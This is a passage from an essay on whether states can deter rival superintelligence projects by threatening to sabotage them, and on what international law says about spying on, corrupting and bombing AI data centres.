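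MIRI also finds the proposal circular. A state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but until it has inspections it can't reliably see whether the rival has crossed the line, so the threat has little force. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but MIRI thinks governments would resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process, in which rough lines lead to talks that clarify them. If communication fails, they think the rival can learn from an early attack that it has gone too far. That could work for an attack on a power station, but engineers who mistake a corrupted training run for a bug won't learn from it where the line is.

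MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at things outsiders can watch, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would make monitoring more practical but would also delay a good deal of useful AI. Drawing the line there has become harder since MIRI suggested it in April 2025, because many enormous sites are now running and a rival would have to shut down what it already has. Schelling thought that forcing a government to undo something was usually harder than deterring it from starting.

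### A threat that the rival believes

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), questions whether the threat is credible. One reason, as Mazarr later summarised it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Crippling a country's whole AI industry would require hitting about that many targets. Stopping one training run might only take an attack on a single site and its power supply, although the laboratory could then move the run elsewhere.

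A state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American data centre would have to take that possibility into account, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which Washington hardens its data centres, hides its progress and commits to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated MAIM regime.

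This makes the American nuclear warning an awkward example for Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite it to show that a vague threat can work. The warning seems to deter a cyberattack on American infrastructure, but MAIM could restrain the United States only if China were willing to launch a very similar attack.

Their better answer is the escalation ladder. China could begin with small cyberattacks and show its resolve as it went, rather than jump from verbal threats to a missile strike. Delaney thinks this would help overcome China's history of issuing "final warnings" that led to little action. But China would have to carry out several attacks before anyone believed the threat, even though deterrence was supposed to avoid attacks.

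Critics also object that governments regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres have already shifted the norm a little. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran never carried out its threat against the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates still reconsidered how to protect the campus, but they kept building. This is an imperfect test of whether threats deter AI development, because Iran wasn't asking the Emirates to give up AI, but it involves one of the few real threats against a frontier AI site.

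### A cost greater than the prize

Rehman and colleagues make a more basic objection. A state that is sabotaged usually loses its AI project, but a state that gives in to the threat also gives up its project. They conclude that the two losses are "essentially the same", so even a threat that everyone believes may not deter.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let B be the value of succeeding, s the probability that sabotage stops the project, and C any punishment beyond losing the project. If giving up is worth nothing, racing pays when

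(1 − s)B − sC > 0, or s < B / (B + C).

If C, the extra punishment when sabotage succeeds, is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If B, the gain from racing when sabotage fails, is 100 and C is 10, sabotage must succeed at least 91 per cent of the time to deter racing. If B and C are both 100, it needs to succeed only half the time.

This assumes that sabotage destroys the project's whole value. MIRI doubts that it would, because developers can restart from an earlier version of the model. Suppose a delayed project keeps 50 of its original value of 100. A punishment of 10 would then deter nobody, because even a state certain of being sabotaged would end up with 50 − 10 = 40. However likely sabotage is, the threat can deter only if the punishment exceeds the value that survives the attack.

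| Situation, with success worth 100 | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| No punishment beyond losing the project | 100% |
| Extra punishment of 10 | 91% |
| Extra punishment of 100 | 50% |
| Extra punishment of 10, and 20 spent on protecting the project | 73% |
| Extra punishment of 10, and a tolerated project worth 70 | 27% |
| Extra punishment of 10, but half the value survives | Cannot deter |
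| Extra punishment of 100, but half the value survives | 67% |

Two of these rows represent replies by Hendrycks and Khoja. They argue that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. In the table, spending 20 on protection lowers the threshold from 91 to 73 per cent, although good protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed.

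Their stronger reply is that a threat can target only the most dangerous method of AI development, an intelligence recursion, and leave slower methods alone. If a state can have a tolerated project worth 70, the recursion is worth only 30 more, and a 27 per cent chance of losing everything is enough to deter it. This is probably the best answer to the RAND objection, and the one that a government designing such a regime should build on. It depends on the rival actually tolerating the slower project and being able to tell it apart from a recursion.

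Raising the punishment is more dangerous. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is denial, but making C as large as B would mean attacking targets unrelated to the project, perhaps ports or power grids. MIRI thinks MAIM would have to move in this direction to be potent enough, and that doing so would increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

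The algebra also assumes that governments care only about the average result. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might give up at a much lower risk of sabotage, to avoid losing a huge investment or starting a war. Frightened or ambitious leaders might continue despite a much higher risk. A government may also let private companies race simply because it fears the country would lose its lead if it interfered.

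### Being left alone

A government that stops its project will worry that the other side is still going. Suppose it would lose 200 if its rival won, and puts the chance of that at one half for as long as its own project is stopped. This expected loss of 100 makes racing more attractive, because success would remove it. With an extra punishment of 100, the threshold rises from 50 per cent to

(100 + 100) / (100 + 100 + 100) ≈ 67 per cent.

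A threat therefore needs less force when it comes with an assurance. The obvious assurance is for the state making the threat to limit its own project too. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while continuing to develop its own. But he thinks a China frightened enough to attack would also be willing to accept limits on both sides. He also considers a more unusual assurance, in which American developers instruct their models not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a version without this rule. He doubts that Washington would restrict itself this much. China would also need some way to check which instructions the models were running on.

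Secret sabotage undermines assurance, because a laboratory that stays below the line but keeps having failed training runs can't tell whether its rival is leaving it alone. Tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, suggest that covert sabotage could be common. MIRI reports that in two such games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI's writer had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game. The sample is small, and players know that nobody will die, but the games produced neither the peaceful stalemate that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for nor the war their critics fear.

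### When a doubtful alarm is enough

So far the question has been whether a threat would stop the racer. The state making the threat has its own calculation, and this is where poor intelligence becomes dangerous. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, e the chance that an attack prevents the danger, L the loss if the rival succeeds, and H the cost of attacking. Attacking pays when

p × e × L > H.

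In the earlier example, only 30 per cent of the service's alarms are true. If an attack has an even chance of working, p × e is 0.15, and attacking is worthwhile if the feared loss is at least about seven times the cost of the attack. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence could easily think the loss was that large. Even if only 7 per cent of alarms were true, a loss 29 times the cost would be enough.

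If leaders think subjugation would be as bad as nuclear war, and that the only serious drawback of a strike is the risk of starting a nuclear war, then on the same figures they would strike whenever they put that risk below 15 per cent. Seven in ten of those strikes would hit a harmless project.

The enormous stakes that make the threat believable also make it easy to trigger by mistake. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with something close to paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself, and answer that a ladder of limited attacks at least makes mistakes less harmful. They are right that a bungled cyberattack is better than a bungled missile strike, but a less drastic option is also easier to justify. A covert attack with a tenth of a strike's downside for the attacker is worth launching when the feared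 loss is a tenth as large, so a ladder may lead to fewer catastrophes but many more attacks.

A government could wait for a second, independent warning, which in the earlier example raised the chance of a real bid to 77 per cent. It will wait only if it thinks it has time.

### How fear feeds on itself

If Beijing worries about an American strike based on a false alarm, it might move some of its chips into hardened buildings. American analysts who see the construction might then raise their estimate of the chance that China is making a secret bid from, say, 5 per cent to 20. On the earlier figures, the next alarm would have a 67 per cent chance of being true, up from 30, even though China moved the chips only out of fear. Chinese leaders can foresee this reaction, so they have a reason to finish the hardening quickly and in secret, or to disrupt American projects first.

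Schelling described the basic mechanism in 1960 as a reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side may prefer peace but knows that the other is frightened, and that frightened governments sometimes strike first. The measures that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, such as continuing talks and published escalation ladders, would help slow this process, but another part of their argument could speed it up. If a rival hardened its project and also refused transparency and negotiation, they would take this as "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions, although a government that only feared being attacked could behave the same way.

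Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. If both governments believe this, the leader has a reason to speed up development as soon as it expects an attack, and the follower has a reason to attack before that happens. Nuclear weapons did not reward speed in this way once both superpowers had nuclear-armed submarines, because building a few more warheads would not have protected either from retaliation.

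The worst outcome would be a dispute over data centres that turned nuclear. According to Delaney, China does not seem able to strike the United States with long-range missiles in a way that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear. American officers watching a missile approach a data centre in Texas would have to decide within minutes what it was carrying. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ends with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which he considers the most severe and the least likely. Such an explosion could damage electronics and power grids across a large area, and he thinks it might set AI back by years, but it would also be a nuclear attack on the whole country.

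Delaney doubts, however, that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Governments can keep command systems disconnected from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile at once would probably leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. If he is right, a rival's superintelligence threatens a nuclear power's survival less than MAIM assumes, and there is less reason to start a war over it. But a government that believed its submarines were about to become visible might put its missiles on higher alert, which would increase the risk of an accidental launch even if the AI never worked.

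### A one-in-four estimate

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these,

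0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

He estimates a 25 per cent chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months. He treats whether the resulting standoff would last for years, and whether it would be a good thing, as separate questions. The same three numbers also imply how likely the sequence is to break down at each stage.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
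| China expects it, but its attacks do not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| The attacks cause the delay, but the United States does not back down | 17% |
| The attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

On these figures, if China causes a serious delay, there is a 40% chance that the United States refuses to give way. Refusal doesn't have to mean war, since the United States might continue developing AI in better-protected data centres. But that chance is uncomfortably high for a policy meant to prevent conflict.

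The estimate also provides little evidence about deterrence in the strict sense, because Delaney's second step requires attacks that cause a delay, whereas a perfect threat would restrain the United States without any attack. He notes that a government expecting sabotage might never race, or never race visibly, but he doesn't give that possibility a separate probability in the multiplication. The figures are his personal judgement, and small changes to them matter. Adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15.

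### A think tank's report and the Chinese press

The possibility of strikes reached a wider public in September 2026, when several news outlets reported that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August, Stokes recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out what might justify American intervention against a Chinese AGI project and what form it could take. He also wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first, and to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels.

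Stokes discusses strikes as the last of several options. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as writing that missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous choice and "carry the most escalation risk". Some coverage was harsher than the quotations it relied on. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" *could* try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents the same quotation as something the United States *should* do. Both also say he considers AGI inevitable, but he explicitly declines to judge whether it will emerge and only imagines a world in which it is close or already exists.

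At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should examine such scenarios. According to Azernews, he wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence would justify aggressive measures. Setting that standard before a crisis is sensible, since frightened officials would be tempted to lower it. His proposal falls well short of calling for an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, went further in Time magazine in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But Yudkowsky was proposing a way to enforce an international moratorium, while Stokes is considering what one country might do alone to keep another from getting ahead.

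Chinese commentators interpreted the idea as a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an opinion piece in a Communist Party newspaper, calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It notes that Kurt Campbell, a founder of the think tank, later worked in the White House, and warns that the idea could enter official policy. It argues that the global digital order will collapse if any country can label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, also objects to using a hypothetical technology as grounds for attacking civilian facilities. The phrase "height of recklessness" in its headline echoes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who had used it to describe such strikes.

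A party newspaper would condemn such a report whatever Chinese strategists privately thought, so the condemnation is weak evidence about Beijing's plans. It does suggest that announcing an escalation ladder might not calm anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to recognise the other's warnings as limited and conditional, but the newspaper read a private think tank's recommendation for an exercise as war fever.

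Chinese officials' expectations of AI matter more than their newspapers' reaction. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

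If these accounts are right, MAIM is not mutual at present. China would have little reason to sabotage American projects, so American companies could race without much fear of sabotage. The United States might threaten China over a bid for superintelligence that China was not making. The situation could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe what American laboratories say about their own plans.

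### Restraint and riding it out

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", which is nearly the opposite of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to back this with public assurances and restraint in using new capabilities. Each would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, the United States would make its society and its AI industry hard to cripple by dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing to work through disruption.

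He bases it on a different forecast, in which superintelligence comes through many small steps, arrives in some fields long before others, and takes years to turn into military or economic power. No country would then gain control over the rest in a single day, so no rival would have to attack by a particular date. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The superpowers were safe because neither could gain from a first strike, while MAIM works only if first strikes on AI projects succeed.

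RAND has published a similar idea, named after the nuclear practice of building forces that can survive an attack and then respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic at the first alarm, which means a smaller L in the attacker's calculation.

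An earlier RAND exercise gives this approach some support. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis game called Robot Insurgency, part of a series set after the arrival of AGI. Participants concluded that a successful response would depend on what the government had built beforehand. They gave priority to more resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and a detailed plan. This result is not very surprising, since people who have just struggled through a simulated emergency are likely to wish they had prepared for it. The exercise also doesn't show whether resilience would have deterred a rival.

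If Mazarr's forecast is wrong and an intelligence recursion turns a lead of months into an overwhelming one, resilience measures such as dispersed data centres and good cybersecurity might not protect the state that falls behind. Its leaders would reconsider a promise not to attack before anything else, and Mazarr acknowledges that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Resilience also does little about a laboratory that loses control of its own AI. A project that no rival can stop from outside is more dangerous to everyone if its owner can't stop it either, and Frelinger and Mueller do not try to limit how fast such projects advance.

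The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether to harden AI projects against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to stay vulnerable so that rivals never need missiles to stop them, whereas Mazarr wants them protected so that nobody is tempted to attack. A government can't fully follow both pieces of advice, and reversing either choice would take years of construction. Espionage would continue in either case. Mazarr asks for the "maximum possible knowledge" of Chinese AI programmes, so even if the United States made the pledge of restraint he proposes, Chinese engineers would keep finding American intruders in their networks and would have to decide whether to believe the pledge.

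## What international law says about spying on and sabotaging AI facilities

An American or Chinese spy who breaks into a laboratory's network in the other country commits a crime under that country's law, but this does not determine whether the government that sent the spy has broken international law. No treaty deals with attacks on AI projects, so lawyers must rely on older treaties and on custom, which is what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. These rules are stricter for operations that cause more harm.

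### Reading a laboratory's secrets

No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general, and most governments practise it. On hacking, lawyers usually start from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding statement of existing law that independent experts wrote at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains that, under the Manual's Rule 32, cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. Most of the experts thought an illegal method stays illegal when spies use it, while a minority thought espionage was an exception.

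The legality of spying therefore depends partly on the method. Reading a laboratory's messages from abroad damages nothing. An agent who enters the country and plugs a device into a server acts on another state's territory without permission, and most of the experts thought this violated that state's sovereignty. A spy who works from an embassy also breaches the treaty on diplomatic relations, which requires diplomats to respect local law. The usual penalty is expulsion.

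Governments disagree about whether remote intrusion breaks international law. The US Defense Department argued in 2020 that no treaty bans espionage and that custom cannot forbid it, even when it involves "some degree of physical or virtual intrusion", because so many states spy. In 2021 the United States added that some remote operations could break international law, but that those with little or no effect most clearly do not. France takes the stricter view that a state may violate French sovereignty by penetrating French systems. In 2024 the African Union went further and said that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another is unlawful. But some states that take a strict view also spy, which makes it hard to show that custom forbids it.

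The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has never decided whether international law prohibits spying. It came closest in 2014, when it ordered Australia not to interfere with communications between Timor-Leste and its lawyers, but Timor-Leste later dropped the case. A government that only reads a rival laboratory's files remotely is probably acting within the law, and it is certainly unlikely to be taken to court.

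The United States and China have made one relevant promise to each other. In September 2015 they agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets and other confidential business information in order to give companies a commercial advantage. Private AI laboratories are companies with trade secrets, including their training methods, so they are the kind of target the two governments had in mind. But the promise covers only theft for that commercial purpose. An agency that reads a laboratory's messages to find out whether an intelligence recursion is near does not break the promise, but it would if it then passed a training method to one of its own country's laboratories.

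The victim can't tell which of these has happened. The promise covers only theft by computer, so it leaves out human sources. It is also a political commitment, and according to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that no binding custom against economic espionage has developed. By 2018 a senior American official had said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the two sides had agreed.

### Corrupting a training run

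The victim has a stronger legal complaint if an intruder changes something. The Tallinn experts broadly agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, and most thought the same if the victim has to repair or replace equipment. They could not agree about milder effects. A corrupted training run is one of these milder cases, because the chips still work and the laboratory has lost only time, electricity and the quality of the model's weights. Britain has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations, so they are unlawful only if they break some other rule.

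The most relevant other rule is the ban on intervention. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The court defined unlawful intervention as coercion over matters a state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Whether to develop advanced AI is such a matter, since no treaty limits it. Sabotage meant to take that choice away looks very much like coercion.

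A saboteur's lawyers could argue that nobody has coerced the state because the project belongs to a company, and that engineers who blame a bug feel no pressure to do anything. These arguments are stronger for one ruined training run than for a long campaign to keep a country from building superintelligence. They also fit badly with mutual assured AI malfunction, in which the rival is supposed to understand the sabotage as a warning, because a clearer warning makes coercion easier to show.

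The Tallinn Manual treats sabotage as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as force. Stuxnet is a natural test case because it broke machines. The Manual's first edition, published in 2013, reports that its experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was a use of force, but disagreed over whether it was also an armed attack. Most states regard an armed attack as the more serious category, and only an armed attack entitles the victim to respond with force. The United States does not distinguish between the two, so in its view Iran could have answered Stuxnet with force if somebody had proved who was responsible. No court has examined the case, and neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to the operation.

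Malware that overheated a laboratory's chips until they failed would probably count as a use of force, since it would closely resemble Stuxnet. An attack on a power station that caused the deaths of hospital patients would probably count too. Corrupting model weights is harder to classify. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 policy paper, argued that the United States could respond with military force if another state destroyed or significantly damaged the New York Stock Exchange in a cyberattack. If severe economic loss is enough, ruining a training run that cost billions might qualify. France has also left open the possibility that a cyber operation could count as force without causing physical damage. Few states have taken that position, so secretly corrupting a model is more likely to be an unlawful intervention than a use of force.

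### Striking a data centre in peacetime

A missile attack on a data centre is clearly a use of force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, with two accepted exceptions. The first is force authorised by the Security Council, but the United States and China both have vetoes and would block any attack on their own projects. The second is the right of self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

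Many governments, including the US government, think a state may also act just before an attack. They cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Middle East Eye describes the modern test as requiring clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow window in which to stop it.

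A training run falls far short of this test. Before an attack could happen, the laboratory would have to finish the model, the model would have to be as powerful as its rivals fear, and the government would have to obtain it and decide to attack. Eliav Lieblich, in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026), calls uncertainty the key problem with striking first, and thinks it gets worse when a justification depends on two uncertain events. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of alarms about a bid for superintelligence were true. If the owner then had an even chance of using superintelligence to attack, the chance of an attack after an alarm would be 15 per cent.

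The state that strikes also has to prove its case. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim that destroying Iranian oil platforms was self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was behind the attacks on shipping it cited. A government that relies on intercepted messages might be unwilling to show them to anyone.

The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, since the reactor was visible, unfinished and not yet dangerous. In Resolution 487 the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, recognised Iraq's right to peaceful technological and nuclear development, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), the United States held that "the military capacity to injure or even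 to destroy another State" was not enough to justify force. That capacity is almost exactly what people fear from superintelligence. The precedent is strong but imperfect, because inspectors had access to Osirak and might have none to an AI project. Hardly any government protested when Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007.

### What the strikes on Iran changed

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 tested the same rules. The Lieber Institute's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* divides lawyers who disagreed about the first attack into those who thought Israel was already at war with Iran and those who asked whether Israel needed to prevent a future attack. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, took the first approach. They said the war had begun by April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and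 missiles at Israel, and argued that a state already at war need not show that each new threat is imminent.

The attack of February 2026 had fewer defenders. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that it was illegal. The two law professors had regarded the 2025 operation as part of a continuing war, but they found the second attack much harder to justify because there had been ceasefires since then and the first attack had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

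In April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made the US government's fullest legal case in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the United States had only resumed an old conflict, and so did not have to show again that force was necessary. Just Security objects that capturing a single soldier can create an armed conflict in the legal sense. If Rubinstein were right, a very small incident could free a state from the limits on starting a war.

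This argument would not help a government that wanted to bomb a Chinese or American data centre, because China and the United States are not fighting each other. The part of the statement that would apply is a footnote in which Rubinstein argues that the "last effective opportunity" to stop a nuclear attack by a hostile regime may come before it has the weapon. He also says that secret development makes such weapons more dangerous, because other states may get no warning. But the statement expressly does not rely on imminence, so the United States has not yet used this reasoning to justify a war.

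### Is a bid for superintelligence an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage the attempt is self-defence. "Act of war" is an awkward term here because, as Carayannis and Draper observe, UN members no longer declare war on each other and the law refers to armed conflicts instead. The pursuit of dominance would justify force only if it counted as an armed attack or an imminent one.

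The best case for sabotaging a rival's AI facilities in self-defence is that self-defence exists to let a state survive. A country that waited until a rival's superintelligence had disabled its submarines could no longer defend itself, so a rule requiring it to wait would make the right useless. Nuclear weapons pose less of a problem, since a state can let a rival build them and still deter an attack. The Security Council could not help, because its permanent members can veto action. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, so it seems strange to be sure that the law forbids a cyberattack on a cooling plant.

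Existing doctrine conflicts with nearly every step of the argument that building an AI model can give another state a right to self-defense. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice hesitated over which weapons a state may use once it has that right, not over what gives it the right. In the Nicaragua case, the court said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. If a state may build missiles without limit, it is hard to see how building a model could be an attack. The builder may also be a private company, whose actions do not normally count as the state's unless the government directs them.

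The weapon's destructive power and the lack of a later opportunity to act, both factors in Rubinstein's statement, would favour the state that strikes. The record of the state it fears would also matter. Iran had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and Shany and Cohen know of no other modern state that has threatened another so openly and for so long. A laboratory that says it wants to cure diseases has made no comparable threat. A claim of self-defence also wouldn't cover the danger that a laboratory loses control of its AI, because an accident is not an attack, even if it kills many people.

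Reactions to the 2026 war give some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that norms will adapt. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies", and several other Western governments avoided judging whether the attack was legal. Shany and Cohen suggest that governments may be returning to an older right of self-preservation, under which a state could do almost anything to survive. They consider this highly problematic because such a right is easy to abuse.

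Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) rejects the idea outright, arguing that states change custom by proposing a rule that would apply to everyone, whereas the United States and Israel wanted an exception only for themselves. This criticism of the two governments is fair, but it does not apply to Hendrycks and Khoja, who accept that China could sabotage an American project on the same grounds. However, no government has been willing to say so, and until one does, their claim is better as a prediction of what frightened states will excuse than as a description of the law.

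### Other ways to excuse sabotage

A government that can't claim self-defence might still excuse sabotage that falls short of force, for example as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking the law. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. A state that takes one because it wrongly believes the other state broke the law is responsible for the harm.

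Building powerful AI breaks no rule of international law, so a state that sabotages a rival's project cannot justify it as a response to a violation. If the rival had agreed to a limit and then exceeded it, corrupting the forbidden training run might be a lawful response. Sabotage would therefore be easier to justify legally as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong, provided that breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck outside its own waters to burn off the oil, and nobody objected. A laboratory about to lose control of a dangerous system looks more like that accident than an armed attack, so necessity fits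 this danger better than self-defence does.

The conditions for pleading necessity are strict. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers entitled it to abandon a dam project on the Danube, finding the dangers too uncertain. The court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to happen, but experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be disastrous at all. A state also loses the plea if it helped to create the danger, a serious problem for a government racing to build the same technology. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would not cover a missile strike.

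States could fill some of these gaps by consenting in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose members would accept "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, and the members would review each action for abuse. A member that cheated would find it harder to complain about an attack, although lawyers dispute whether a state can agree in advance to let others use force against it. Countries that never joined would not have consented to any of these actions.

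### When a data centre becomes a target in war

Once fighting starts, a separate set of rules governs what each side may attack, and it applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. A strike on a foreign data centre would itself start an armed conflict, so the rules would cover even the first missile. An attacker with a valid claim of self-defence could still break the law by hitting a building that the rules protect.

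Only military objectives are lawful targets. An object becomes one if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to data centres. A data centre qualifies if it processes military intelligence or runs an AI system for choosing targets. It does not qualify merely because its operator has a military contract, if the armed forces use a different building. A site that once trained a model the armed forces now use does not qualify on that basis either, because destroying the site would not take the model away from them.

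A new frontier model falls between these examples. Its data centre could be a lawful target before training finished if the armed forces were almost certain to use the model, but if they only might use it, the military advantage would be speculative and the attack unlawful. A rival's fear that a commercial model will one day bring dominance is therefore a weak legal justification for bombing the data centre. The United States has made its own data centres a little more exposed by claiming that an enemy's "war-sustaining" industries can be targets, a view many other states reject.

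Whether Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were lawful depends on facts that outsiders lack. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls them the first documented deliberate targeting of such commercial data centres in a military operation. Vincent Boulanin, an arms researcher, told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept (2026) that a centre used "solely or primarily" for military purposes is a target, and that this includes centres supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Both can be right, because nobody has shown that the Pentagon used the Gulf sites. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish what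 a building is used for before hitting it, and must treat it as civilian if in doubt.

Attacking even a lawful target may be illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers, and 1,000 work for the enemy's armed forces while the rest serve hospitals, banks and shops. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective and that the attacker can ignore the loss of the other 9,000 servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that loss. It would also expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as hacking only the military servers.

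On either view, harm to people matters more than damage to machines. If patients would foreseeably die because a hospital lost its records, the attacker has to weigh those deaths against the military gain. According to Just Security, customers' loss of access to their bank accounts does not count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Backups protect the patients, but they also reduce the military gain, because the enemy can move its work elsewhere.

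Governments have duties towards their own civilians too, and should keep military computing away from essential civilian services where they can. South Korea, for example, has a separate data centre for its defence documents. SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, wants governments and companies to take such precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets. Hendrycks and colleagues advise putting AI data centres in remote places with their own power supply, which would also help protect civilians.

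### Threatening what the law forbids

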